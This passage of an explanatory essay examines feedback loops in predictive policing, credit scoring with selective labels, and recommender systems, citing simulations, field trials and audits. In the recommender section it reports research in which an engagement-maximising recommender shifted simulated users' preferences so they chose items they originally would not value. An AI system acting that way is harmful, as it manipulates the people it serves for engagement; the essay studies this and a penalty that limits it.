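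*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines what happens when that assumption fails. In a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent across districts. In Usaquén, 18 percent of residents had been victims of a crime in half a year, and 13 percent of those victims reported it. In Kennedy, 13 percent had been victims, and 28 percent of them reported it. Per resident, Usaquén therefore had more victims than Kennedy but about a third fewer reports.

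The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these rates and fitted a model similar to PredPol's to the reported crimes alone. Each day the model selected the 50 square kilometres with the highest predicted crime. On average, it predicted 20.4 percent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126.1 percent in Kennedy. Usaquén is one of the city's richest districts, and the errors did not follow class differences. Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but the model often still selected the wrong places within a district.

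This simulation has no feedback loop because its patrols affect neither crime nor reporting. Real patrols may affect both. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which people became less likely to report crimes after the police had stopped or approached them, and a study of Milwaukee in which calls fell, especially in Black neighbourhoods, after publicity about police violence against an unarmed Black man. Heavy policing could therefore reduce the reports from an area and make it look safer than it is. If patrols deter crime, reports fall because there is less crime to report, but the next forecast may still move officers away from a place where they were preventing it. Both loops run in the opposite direction to the urn's. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a simulation of Baltimore, also leaves out the effect of patrols on crime.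 Its researchers expect that the bias of such systems could change direction in longer runs.

### What happened on real streets

The best field experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each morning the algorithm and a human analyst separately chose 20 boxes, and a random draw decided whose map the officers received. The officers did not know whose map they had. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported on this trial and another in Kent, England, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) then compared the Los Angeles arrests under the two sets of maps in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol.

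Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days, across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise on algorithm days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. They attribute this to the higher crime rate in the places the algorithm chose. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5 percent against 14.9 percent. But if some of those crimes were discovered only because officers were there, dividing by recorded crime would hide part of the algorithm's effect on arrests.

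The trial is good evidence that, over some months, this algorithm did not skew arrests by ethnicity more than the analysts' choices did. Brantingham and colleagues note that it cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods. It also was not designed to detect a feedback loop. The two methods alternated within the same divisions, so anything officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's later maps as well as the algorithm's. The forecasts also concerned burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues advise pessimism about systems that use arrests or offences that depend on officers' discretion.

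Other field results suggest that the urn model's feedback loop may often be weak. In a Pittsburgh experiment described by Akpinar and colleagues, officers made four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots. Patrols that deter crime but rarely discover any add little to the data. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes an earlier comparison of PredPol's forecasts with arrests in 11 police departments, which found that arrest rates in the selected places were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. The same investigation found that forecasts across 38 jurisdictions disproportionately pointed to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Skewed forecasts cause harm only if somebody acts on them, and the arrest figures provide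 little evidence that officers did.

Police forecasts apparently did not produce the crime data in Plainfield, New Jersey. The police told The Markup that they had bought the forecasting software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Officers were present for only 129 of 23,760 predictions in 2018, and the department called those visits coincidences. The Markup could therefore check the forecasts against outcomes that the forecasts had hardly influenced. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), its news story on the results, reports that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions without a patrol matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate below half a percent.

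That figure sounds worse than it is. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the period, about one a day, while the software issued 80 predictions a day. If each crime matched one prediction, predicting every crime would have produced a success rate of only 1.4 percent. The share of crimes predicted is a better measure, and the software predicted only 34 of the 336. But nobody followed the forecasts, so this test can't show whether following them creates a feedback loop.

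None of these studies measured a runaway loop in a working deployment. Measuring one would require the forecasts, a log of where officers went, the source of every incident, a measure of crime that did not depend on the police, and some randomly chosen patrols for comparison. Police departments seldom had even the log. Plainfield was the only jurisdiction to give The Markup enough of this information to analyse, and its crime reports did not indicate whether an officer had discovered each incident or a resident had reported it. Without that distinction, the repair by Ensign and colleagues would not work there either. Because departments used these systems without keeping the records needed to detect a loop, the lack of a measured one is only weak evidence that none occurred.

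### Withdrawal and return

American cities gave up PredPol for several reasons, but a measured feedback loop was not among them. Some cancelled their contracts in 2018 and 2019 because of the cost. Mountain View, California, had spent more than $60,000 over five years. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. An internal audit in Los Angeles found too little data in March 2019 to tell whether the software had reduced crime, and the police department ended its programme in April 2020. Two months later Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing with the support of civil liberties and racial justice groups.

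The company said that leaving out race data eliminated the possibility of civil rights violations. Lum and Isaac's results contradict this, since an algorithm can learn a racial pattern from places alone. In 2023 the company did not reply to The Markup's questions about Plainfield, and it planned to close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired the company's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the prediction model's source code. Anyone who now wants to trace that model's effects has no working vendor to ask, and it is not obvious who owns the code.

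Police forecasting has continued after the product ended. In July 2026, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, described the most disciplined and transparent forms of forecasting by place as a natural extension of hot-spot policing. It also urged police to confirm that such tools work. The EU bans some predictions of whether an individual will commit a crime.

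In August 2025 the UK government announced a real-time crime map for England and Wales, with an initial £4 million and a target date of 2030 (Biometric Update, *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype*). The map should "detect, track and predict" concentrations of knife crime, theft, anti-social behaviour and violence against women and girls, according to *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* from the public research funder UKRI. The Green MP Siân Berry proposed a ban on predictive policing in an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, arguing that such systems would always rely on flawed police data (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*).

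In April 2026 the UK government announced that it had given police forces maps of knife-crime hot spots, precise to 0.1 square kilometres. It is spending more than £26 million on extra patrols, cameras, live facial recognition and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors) in the 27 force areas that account for 90 percent of knife crime in England and Wales. To get the money, forces must draw up plans to cut knife crime in each small area by at least a third over two years, according to Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots*.

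Knife arches and searches find knives that nobody would have reported. If those finds count as knife crime, a successful search operation will make an area look more dangerous, raise its ranking on the next map and count against the force's own target. Hospital records of stab wounds depend much less on where the police look, so a force could use them to check whether a hot spot on the map reflects violence or searches.

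## How do lending models shape the repayment data they learn from?

Someone who is refused a loan never repays it or defaults on it, so a lender can't check its refusals the way a police force can check its maps against hospital records. *Hidden Tails* (2026) draws on 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lending marketplace. Of these, 53,367 led to loans with a known outcome and 337,277, or 86 percent, were refused. Lenders also influence the outcomes they do observe, by setting interest rates and by giving applicants a score to improve.

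### A refusal leaves no record

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $400 on each default. It breaks even at a default risk of 20 percent and refuses anyone above that. Every year 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and in both groups 10 percent would default. The bank starts with records of only ten loans per group. By chance, none of the ten borrowers in group A defaulted and three of the ten in group B did. (With a true risk of 10 percent, three or more defaults in ten loans happen about 7 percent of the time.)

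| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate from the first ten loans | 0% | 30% |
| New loans in the first year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Estimate after one year | 9.9% | 30% |
| Estimate after ten years | 10% | 30% |

Both estimates started out wrong, but the bank corrected only the one that led it to lend. A bank that is too optimistic about a group loses money and learns from the losses, while one that is too pessimistic makes no loans that could reveal its error. In this example, the bank turns away 900 people a year who would have repaid and forgoes $50,000 in profit, yet its model fits its new records almost perfectly. A real model scores individuals and generalises from similar applicants, so a "group" could be any set of people it treats alike, such as those with short credit histories.

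*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that the error can be as large as the model's range allows, even if nobody responds to the model. In its counterexample, every applicant would repay. The model's only parameter is a nonnegative weight on a feature that a tenth of applicants have, and the bank accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50 percent. With complete records, the best weight is zero, which puts everyone's predicted chance at exactly 50 percent, so everyone gets a loan. But a bank that starts with any positive weight lends only to people with the feature. They all repay, so the next retraining raises the weight to its maximum, and the bank permanently refuses the other nine tenths of applicants.

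Tests on past loans have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants. Even people who know about this mistake can easily make it. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, warns that a scorecard built on approved applicants lacks evidence about the others. Yet it applies such a scorecard to refused applicants, finds none in the low-risk category, and concludes that the refusals reflected genuine risk. But the scorecard would have given those businesses the same scores whether or not they would have repaid.

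### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. In a simple version, the lender predicts these outcomes with a model fitted to approved applicants, adds the predictions to the training data as if they were real, and fits the model again. In the example above, this would add 1,000 predicted outcomes for group B, with a default rate of 30 percent, and the bank would become more confident in its mistake.

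More elaborate versions face the same shortage of evidence. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. Without further assumptions, the default rate if the bank had accepted everyone could be anywhere from 1.7 percent, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, to 60.8 percent, if none would. The paper concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is meant to correct. It also reports a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over repeated retraining, such methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of target cases that a model finds. The two measures can diverge because defaults are rare. At the German bank, a model that predicted no defaults would be 96 percent accurate for approved borrowers but would find none of the defaulters.

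*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites work from 2004 in which Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference and found that it held only under narrow conditions. The features recorded for refused applications may also differ from those recorded for loans. *Hidden Tails* notes that LendingClub's files give the amount requested for refused applications, but for loans they give an amount that the company may have reduced. Credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders, can show how a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender. But that loan may have had a different price, and people who find another lender may not be typical of those refused.

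Another remedy is to give more weight to the records of borrowers who were less likely to be approved, much as Ensign and colleagues' repair for police data corrects for the share of patrols. If an approved applicant had a one in ten chance of getting the loan, their record counts ten times. But this requires every applicant to have some chance of approval. Under a fixed cut-off, applicants below it have none, so there are no repayment records for them to weight.

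*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* simulated 400 rounds of lending, each with 100,000 applicants. A method that combined such weights with estimated outcomes diverged, and retraining only on approved applicants ended further from the correct stable point than the researchers' own method. Their method assumes the worst about refused applicants, within limits inferred from similar people who got loans. But those limits depend on how sharply repayment can differ between similar applicants, which a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn from the records of approved applicants. In one version, the researchers estimated it by approving a small number of simulated applicants at random.

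### Lending in order to learn

A real lender could do the same, an approach known as exploratory lending. Suppose the bank in the example lends to 50 randomly chosen applicants from group B. If their true risk is 10 percent, about five default and the bank makes $2,500. Its estimate for the group falls to 8 defaults in 60 loans, or 13 percent, and it starts lending to everyone in the group. If the original estimate of 30 percent was right, about 15 default and the bank loses $2,500. That loss is small compared with the $50,000 a year the bank could gain, although the possible loss would be much larger for mortgages than for small personal loans.

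When an exploratory loan fails, the bank loses money and the borrower is left with a debt and a damaged credit record, which other lenders will see. The benefit goes to the bank and to later applicants from the same group. If the bank forgave these debts, it would bear more of the loss, but borrowers who expected forgiveness might repay less often, which would make the records misleading. Refusing everyone in group B also harms the creditworthy people who go without loans every year, but they are harder to identify than 15 people with new defaults. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* leaves the social harm of gathering data this way to future work, and its support for random acceptance comes from theory and simulation.

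### When the price causes the default

The earlier example of a bank whose interest rates doubled its default rate assumed that borrowers were very sensitive to price. The best-known theory of such effects concerns companies. Manso (2013), in *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, models a firm whose interest payments rise when its credit rating falls. The rating agency wants its ratings to match the firm's probability of default, and the firm's owners choose when to default. The firm is likely to survive if a high rating keeps its interest payments low, but it defaults sooner if a low rating raises them. Both ratings can be accurate, so the same firm can have two stable points. In a numerical example in Manso's 2011 draft, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10 percent of the firm's asset value at the low-rating stable point and close to zero at the high-rating one.

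Manso concludes that agencies should care about the borrower's survival as well as accuracy. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites this work as an example of a documented effect on a bank's clients. Manso's result is theoretical, however, and households that run out of money don't choose when to default the way the firm's owners do.

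Experimental evidence on consumers suggests a much weaker effect than the invented example did. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which a Mexican bank randomly assigned interest rates between 15 and 45 percent to 144,000 cardholders for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45 to 15 percent reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19 percent. Mexican central bank regulators had predicted a reduction of 8.6 points. The newest borrowers, who defaulted most often, showed no effect.

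These figures give a rough idea of how strong the loop might be. If a bank added one percentage point of interest for each point of predicted risk, each point of predicted risk would raise default by about 0.08 points, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example. Retraining would then raise a 20 percent default rate to about 22 percent instead of 40. Steeper pricing would strengthen the loop. Castellanos and colleagues also found that losing a job raised the probability of default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the change in interest rates over the same period.

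High rates also change who borrows. In *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman 2007), a South African lender mailed 58,000 offers with random interest rates, and some people who accepted then learned that their actual rate was lower. Comparing people who accepted the same offer but paid different rates separates the effect of the rate itself from the effect of who was willing to accept it. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Interest Rates and Consumer Credit in South Africa* reports that higher rates reduced repayment, and that people offered more than the standard rate were 36 percent less likely to apply.

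*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about credit scores. When someone applies for credit, the lender's inquiry can lower their score. The scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one, so two people with the same credit report can have different scores because one made a second application a day later than the other. Around the 14-day limit, an additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default did not change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with earlier serious payment problems. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between score and default in the latter group is self-fulfilling.

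This is strong evidence that scores can cause some of the defaults they predict, because the score changed while the borrower's record did not. It doesn't isolate the effect of interest rates, since a lower score can also lead to refusals or smaller credit limits. It also measures only how scores affect default and doesn't follow a scoring model through successive retrainings. Purnanandam and Wirth found a larger effect, according to an abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*. They used a regulatory change in March 2020 to compare borrowers of similar risk in an online lending marketplace. A FICO score (the most common type of American credit score) that was one standard deviation higher reduced default over the next year by 76 percent. A standard deviation is far more than five points, and the pandemic made that year unusual for borrowers.

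Duarte and Fonseca also show that the effect on borrowers depends on the score supplier's goal. A supplier that wants accurate forecasts has a reason to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one that wants to separate defaulters from non-defaulters does not, because every default that a low score causes makes the score look better at telling the two groups apart.

Actual loan prices may not respond smoothly to risk, either. Johnson, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *FinTech Lending with LowTech Pricing*, found that online lenders still relied heavily on conventional credit scores and charged nonprime (weaker-score) borrowers rates 45 percent higher than those of prime borrowers. Within each segment, rates barely varied with default risk. A few points on a credit score could therefore change the rate a lot for a borrower near the boundary between segments but very little for anyone else.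 The convergence theorem does not cover outcomes that jump like this.

An ordinary loan file would show none of these effects. If software calculates every rate from the applicant's features, applicants with identical features always get the same rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in such data it is generally impossible to tell whether the features or the rate led to a default. The two can be separated under certain conditions, such as when the predictions include some randomness, but only if the lender has kept a record of the predictions.

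### Applicants who respond to the score

Borrowers can also change their behaviour to raise their scores, which sometimes benefits everyone. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 people repaying student loans. Those who received messages that they could view their FICO score made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. The higher scores reflected better repayment, so a model retrained on these records would learn from a real change in behaviour.

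Other changes improve the score without making repayment more likely, and the evidence about retraining on them comes from simulation. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, simulated people who adjusted their features to suit each new model. Four fifths of the simulated data came from a majority group. After 30 rounds, ordinary retraining settled on a model that was about 89 percent accurate for the majority and 54 percent accurate for the minority. A method that gives extra weight to the cases with the largest errors was about 69 percent accurate for the majority and 67 percent for the minority, but less accurate overall.

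The feedback loop did not create that gap. The researchers had built the data so that no model of the permitted type could fit both groups well, and the figures barely changed when the simulated people responded 50 times as strongly.

### What a fairness rule does to later scores

A lender might try to help a disadvantaged group by adopting a fairness rule. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what such rules do to the group's credit scores after one round of lending. They write the change in a group's average score as

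Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

The sum runs over all scores *x*. π(x) is the share of the group with that score, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in a borrower's score afterwards. Refused applicants' scores stay the same on average. In the main simulation, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

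The bank needs more than a two-thirds chance of repayment to break even. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at 80 percent, and if it loses ten times as much, at 91 percent. A bank that maximises profit therefore lends only to people whose scores should rise, and it refuses some others who would also benefit. A fairness rule that makes it lend to more of these people raises the group's average score. The gain shrinks as lending expands to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. At a certain lending rate the gain reaches zero, and above that rate the average falls below its level before any lending.

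Liu and colleagues compare two rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, and equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay. Either rule can raise or lower the disadvantaged group's scores. Demographic parity is riskier when that group is small, because the bank then chooses a common rate that suits the majority. Equal opportunity can give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximisation would, if the bank was already approving a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

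The researchers applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as profit maximisation. When the bank lost ten times as much as it earned on a repaid loan, neither rule lowered the average, because the bank started out more cautious and had more room to expand lending. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers assumed the gains and losses, and no bank lent under these rules.

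They also show that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, as it did with group B in the earlier example. Under demographic parity, the bank would have lent to both groups because its expected profit on A exceeded its expected loss on B, and the repayment records would then have corrected its estimate for B. A rule meant to distribute loans fairly can therefore correct a low estimate as exploratory lending does, but on a much larger scale and at greater risk if the estimate is right.

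Later researchers modeled how one round of decisions affects the next. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model by Mouzannar and colleagues in which decisions change the share of qualified people in each group, and one by Zhang and colleagues in which decisions change how many customers from each group stay. Under such models, a lender has to consider who will apply next time as well as what happens to current borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a training algorithm that looks for the most accurate model that keeps a chosen measure of later impact within a limit.

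*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can check demographic parity from its decisions alone, but a rule that refers to repayment, such as equal opportunity, depends partly on outcomes that refused applicants never had. Equal opportunity did less damage than demographic parity in Liu and colleagues' simulation, but a real lender cannot verify that it has met equal opportunity without estimating the missing outcomes, which is again a form of reject inference.

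### Who controls each link

In the United States, lenders report repayments to three large credit bureaus, and companies such as FICO and VantageScore supply the formulas that turn those records into credit scores. Many lenders add their own models. Lenders, bureaus and score suppliers therefore each control part of the loop.

| Link in the loop | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Which applicants get loans, including exploratory ones | Lender |
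| What interest rate goes with each score | Lender |
| Which repayments enter the shared files | Lenders report them and the bureau keeps them |
| How a file becomes a score, including the treatment of inquiries | Score supplier |
| What the score is fitted to achieve, and when it is refitted | Score supplier |

The bank that wrongly refuses group B can correct the mistake on its own because it decides who gets a loan. The supplier can't approve anyone, and the bureau can't record a repayment that never happened. The supplier is better placed to address self-fulfilling scores, since it can change how inquiries count or what the score is meant to achieve. A single lender has less influence over them, because a customer it charges a fair rate may still default when other lenders react to the same lower score.

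When different companies hold these roles, each has only part of the evidence. The lender knows whom it refused and what it charged, but little about what its customers pay elsewhere. The bureau sees repayments to many lenders, but doesn't know why they turned applicants down. In Germany one company, SCHUFA, keeps the files and calculates the scores, and the EU's highest court has ruled on its part in lenders' decisions.

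## Do recommender systems change the tastes they predict?

A recommender system chooses the few items a person sees from far more than anyone could look through. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the output of X, formerly Twitter, at about 400 million posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The system removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for each user and ranks them, usually by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten types of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

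The user's reactions then become training data. Like a lender's records, these data leave out whatever the system never offered, though trying out an unfamiliar video is far less risky than trying out a loan. People also click more on items at the top of a list, so the recorded clicks partly reflect the system's ranking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays half of the songs a music service suggests from either. If the service suggests 90 jazz songs and 10 folk songs, the listener plays 45 and 5, and a model that counts plays will estimate that this person likes jazz nine times as much as folk. The listener's taste has not changed, and dividing plays by suggestions recovers it. After a year of such suggestions, however, the listener might have grown fonder of jazz and play 60 percent of the suggested jazz songs and 40 percent of the folk songs.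 Dividing by suggestions would measure the new taste correctly but would not show that the service had caused it. To find that out, someone would have to compare the listener with similar people who had received different suggestions.

Better statistics can correct distorted data about people's tastes but can't undo a change in the tastes themselves. It is also not obvious that anyone should want to undo such a change, since people come to like many of their favourite things by being shown them.

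### Fixed tastes, distorted records

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt isolated the effect of distorted records by simulating 100 users whose tastes never changed. They added ten new items at every step. Each user had a good estimate of how much they would enjoy every item, on a scale from 0 to 1, but discounted that estimate according to the item's place in the list. An item in place *n* counted for n^(−0.8) of its value, which is 16 percent in tenth place. A user would therefore pick a top-ranked item worth 0.2 over a tenth-ranked item worth 1.

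The researchers compared four common recommendation methods. Three were based on overall popularity, the attributes of items, and friends' choices. The fourth, matrix factorisation, infers hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's past choices. They also included a random ordering and an ideal recommender that was given each user's true tastes. In one version they trained each method once, halfway through, and in another they retrained it at every step after a short start-up period.

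To measure how alike people had become, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two people who each chose ten items, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or one third. Because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, the researchers compared each pair's score with its score under the ideal recommender.

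When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they should have been, but this excess later faded. With constant retraining, the excess kept growing under all four methods, without users enjoying their choices correspondingly more. The users who fell furthest short of the ideal were generally those whose choices had converged most. In a preliminary test, weighting the records to correct for the recommender's influence made users both less alike and better off. The repairs for police and loan data use the same idea.

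### Tastes that respond to clicks

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the tastes move. Their model has one user, whose interest in an item is a number μ, positive for things the user likes. The chance of a click is p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For a self-reinforcing item, every click raises μ by a small amount δ, and every display without a click lowers it by δ. The average change per display is then

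δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1)

When the user's interest μ is 0, they click half the time and the average change is zero. At μ = 1 they click 73 percent of the time, so interest rises by 0.46δ on average, and at μ = −1 it falls by the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to grow stronger. Jiang and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, interest in an item will move towards plus or minus infinity if the system keeps showing it forever, which they call degeneration.

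They then simulated 100 items for 5,000 steps, showing the user five at a time. Under every recommender except a random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five that reinforced themselves most. A recommender given the user's exact current interests caused faster drift than two that had to learn them from clicks. Random recommendations also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

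In the simulation with fixed tastes, problems come from misreading the data, so a recommender with a perfectly accurate model of those tastes is ideal. But when clicks strengthen tastes, as in the other simulation, the same accuracy makes the drift worse. A platform that doesn't know whether its recommendations change tastes in this way can't tell whether a more accurate model will help its users.

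Jiang and colleagues suggest two remedies: continual random exploration and a constantly growing stock of items, so that the system need not show any item forever. Neither fully solves the problem. Adding a little noise to the recommender with perfect information sped up the drift, because the noise led it to more self-reinforcing items, and only larger amounts slowed the drift. With five new items at every step, the recommenders that learned from clicks stopped driving interests to extremes, but those with perfect information did not.

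Evidence from a real platform only partly fits this picture. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* describes a one-year observational study of new users on a large short-video service. What people watched became more uniform, but more accurate personalisation did not necessarily narrow it further, and the users' own narrow preferences played an important part. Without a comparison group, such a study can't show what the same people would have watched under a different recommender.

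### Estimating a shift before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. The researchers train a neural network on past records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. The researchers then use the network to simulate a series of choices with a recommender that no real person has used. The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and past data from a varied set of recommenders.

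It also needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two sets of preferences for comparison: those users started with, and those they would develop if they saw random items, which stand in for having no recommender. They then ask how much someone with each set of preferences would have valued the items the user actually chose.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Some of their recommenders aimed only at the next choice, while others used reinforcement learning, which rewards the result of a whole sequence of actions, to maximise long-run engagement. The training also rewarded half of all the recommenders for showing items that a user with the comparison preferences would have valued, which penalised shifts away from those preferences.

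| Recommender's aim | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that made their choices more predictable. The items users ended up choosing had no value by the tastes they started with. The training objective created an influence incentive because it rewarded changing people as well as serving them. The recommender that aimed only at the next choice moved users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30 percent.

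These figures rest on the simulated users' true preferences, which a platform would not have. When the researchers trained an unpenalised long-run recommender on their estimated model of users, its total across the three scores was 7.17 under that model but 3.36 under the true preferences. The estimate still ranked the penalised version higher, so it could help in choosing between two designs, but it badly understated the harm from the worse one. Carroll and colleagues also built the simulated users so that a recommender would gain from shifting their preferences, and the penalised systems did well on scores they had been trained to raise. The experiment shows that the method can work where the danger exists, but not how common the danger is.

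### Bots and short sessions on YouTube

Critics have long claimed that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme political videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of 125 real users, 93 of whom watched far-right videos to varying degrees. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

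On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real user had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of these videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long, although a few remained on the homepage after 90.

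This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019, pushes people towards extremes whatever they choose to watch. But the experiments only test how recommendations respond to a viewing history. They use bots, which have no tastes to change, so they can't show whether recommendations have a lasting effect on a viewer's tastes, and they don't test retraining on the result. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between the real user's videos and the recommended ones as the user's own preference. Yet YouTube had been making recommendations to these people for as long as they had used it. If those recommendations had shaped someone's tastes, the researchers would be attributing the result to the person.

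Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied people instead of bots in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, chose from four recommendations at a time, and watched up to five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations had the same slant as the last video, and for others two did. The remaining experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not.

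The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Each person had one session of 15 to 30 minutes, and the recommendations followed a fixed design that did not learn from participants. The researchers say they cannot rule out effects of long-term viewing or effects on small, susceptible groups.

Results from industry suggest that effects measured over half an hour may poorly predict effects over a year. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a YouTube experiment that made homepage recommendations more varied for over four months. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew with time. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. These trials measured use of a service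 rather than political opinion, which may well be harder to change.

### What people want and what they come to think

Engagement can misrepresent tastes even without a feedback loop. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The engagement-based tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much tweets typically differ from one another.) Overall, users wanted to see the engagement-based tweets very slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18.

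Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site. A model retrained on that behaviour would tend to keep showing political tweets that people said they would rather not see. But ranking by what people say they want has its own bias. When Milli and colleagues reordered the collected tweets that way, anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opposing side stayed about as common.

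This audit compares feeds at one moment, so it tests a single exposure. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm also influences their baseline, the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in that feed.
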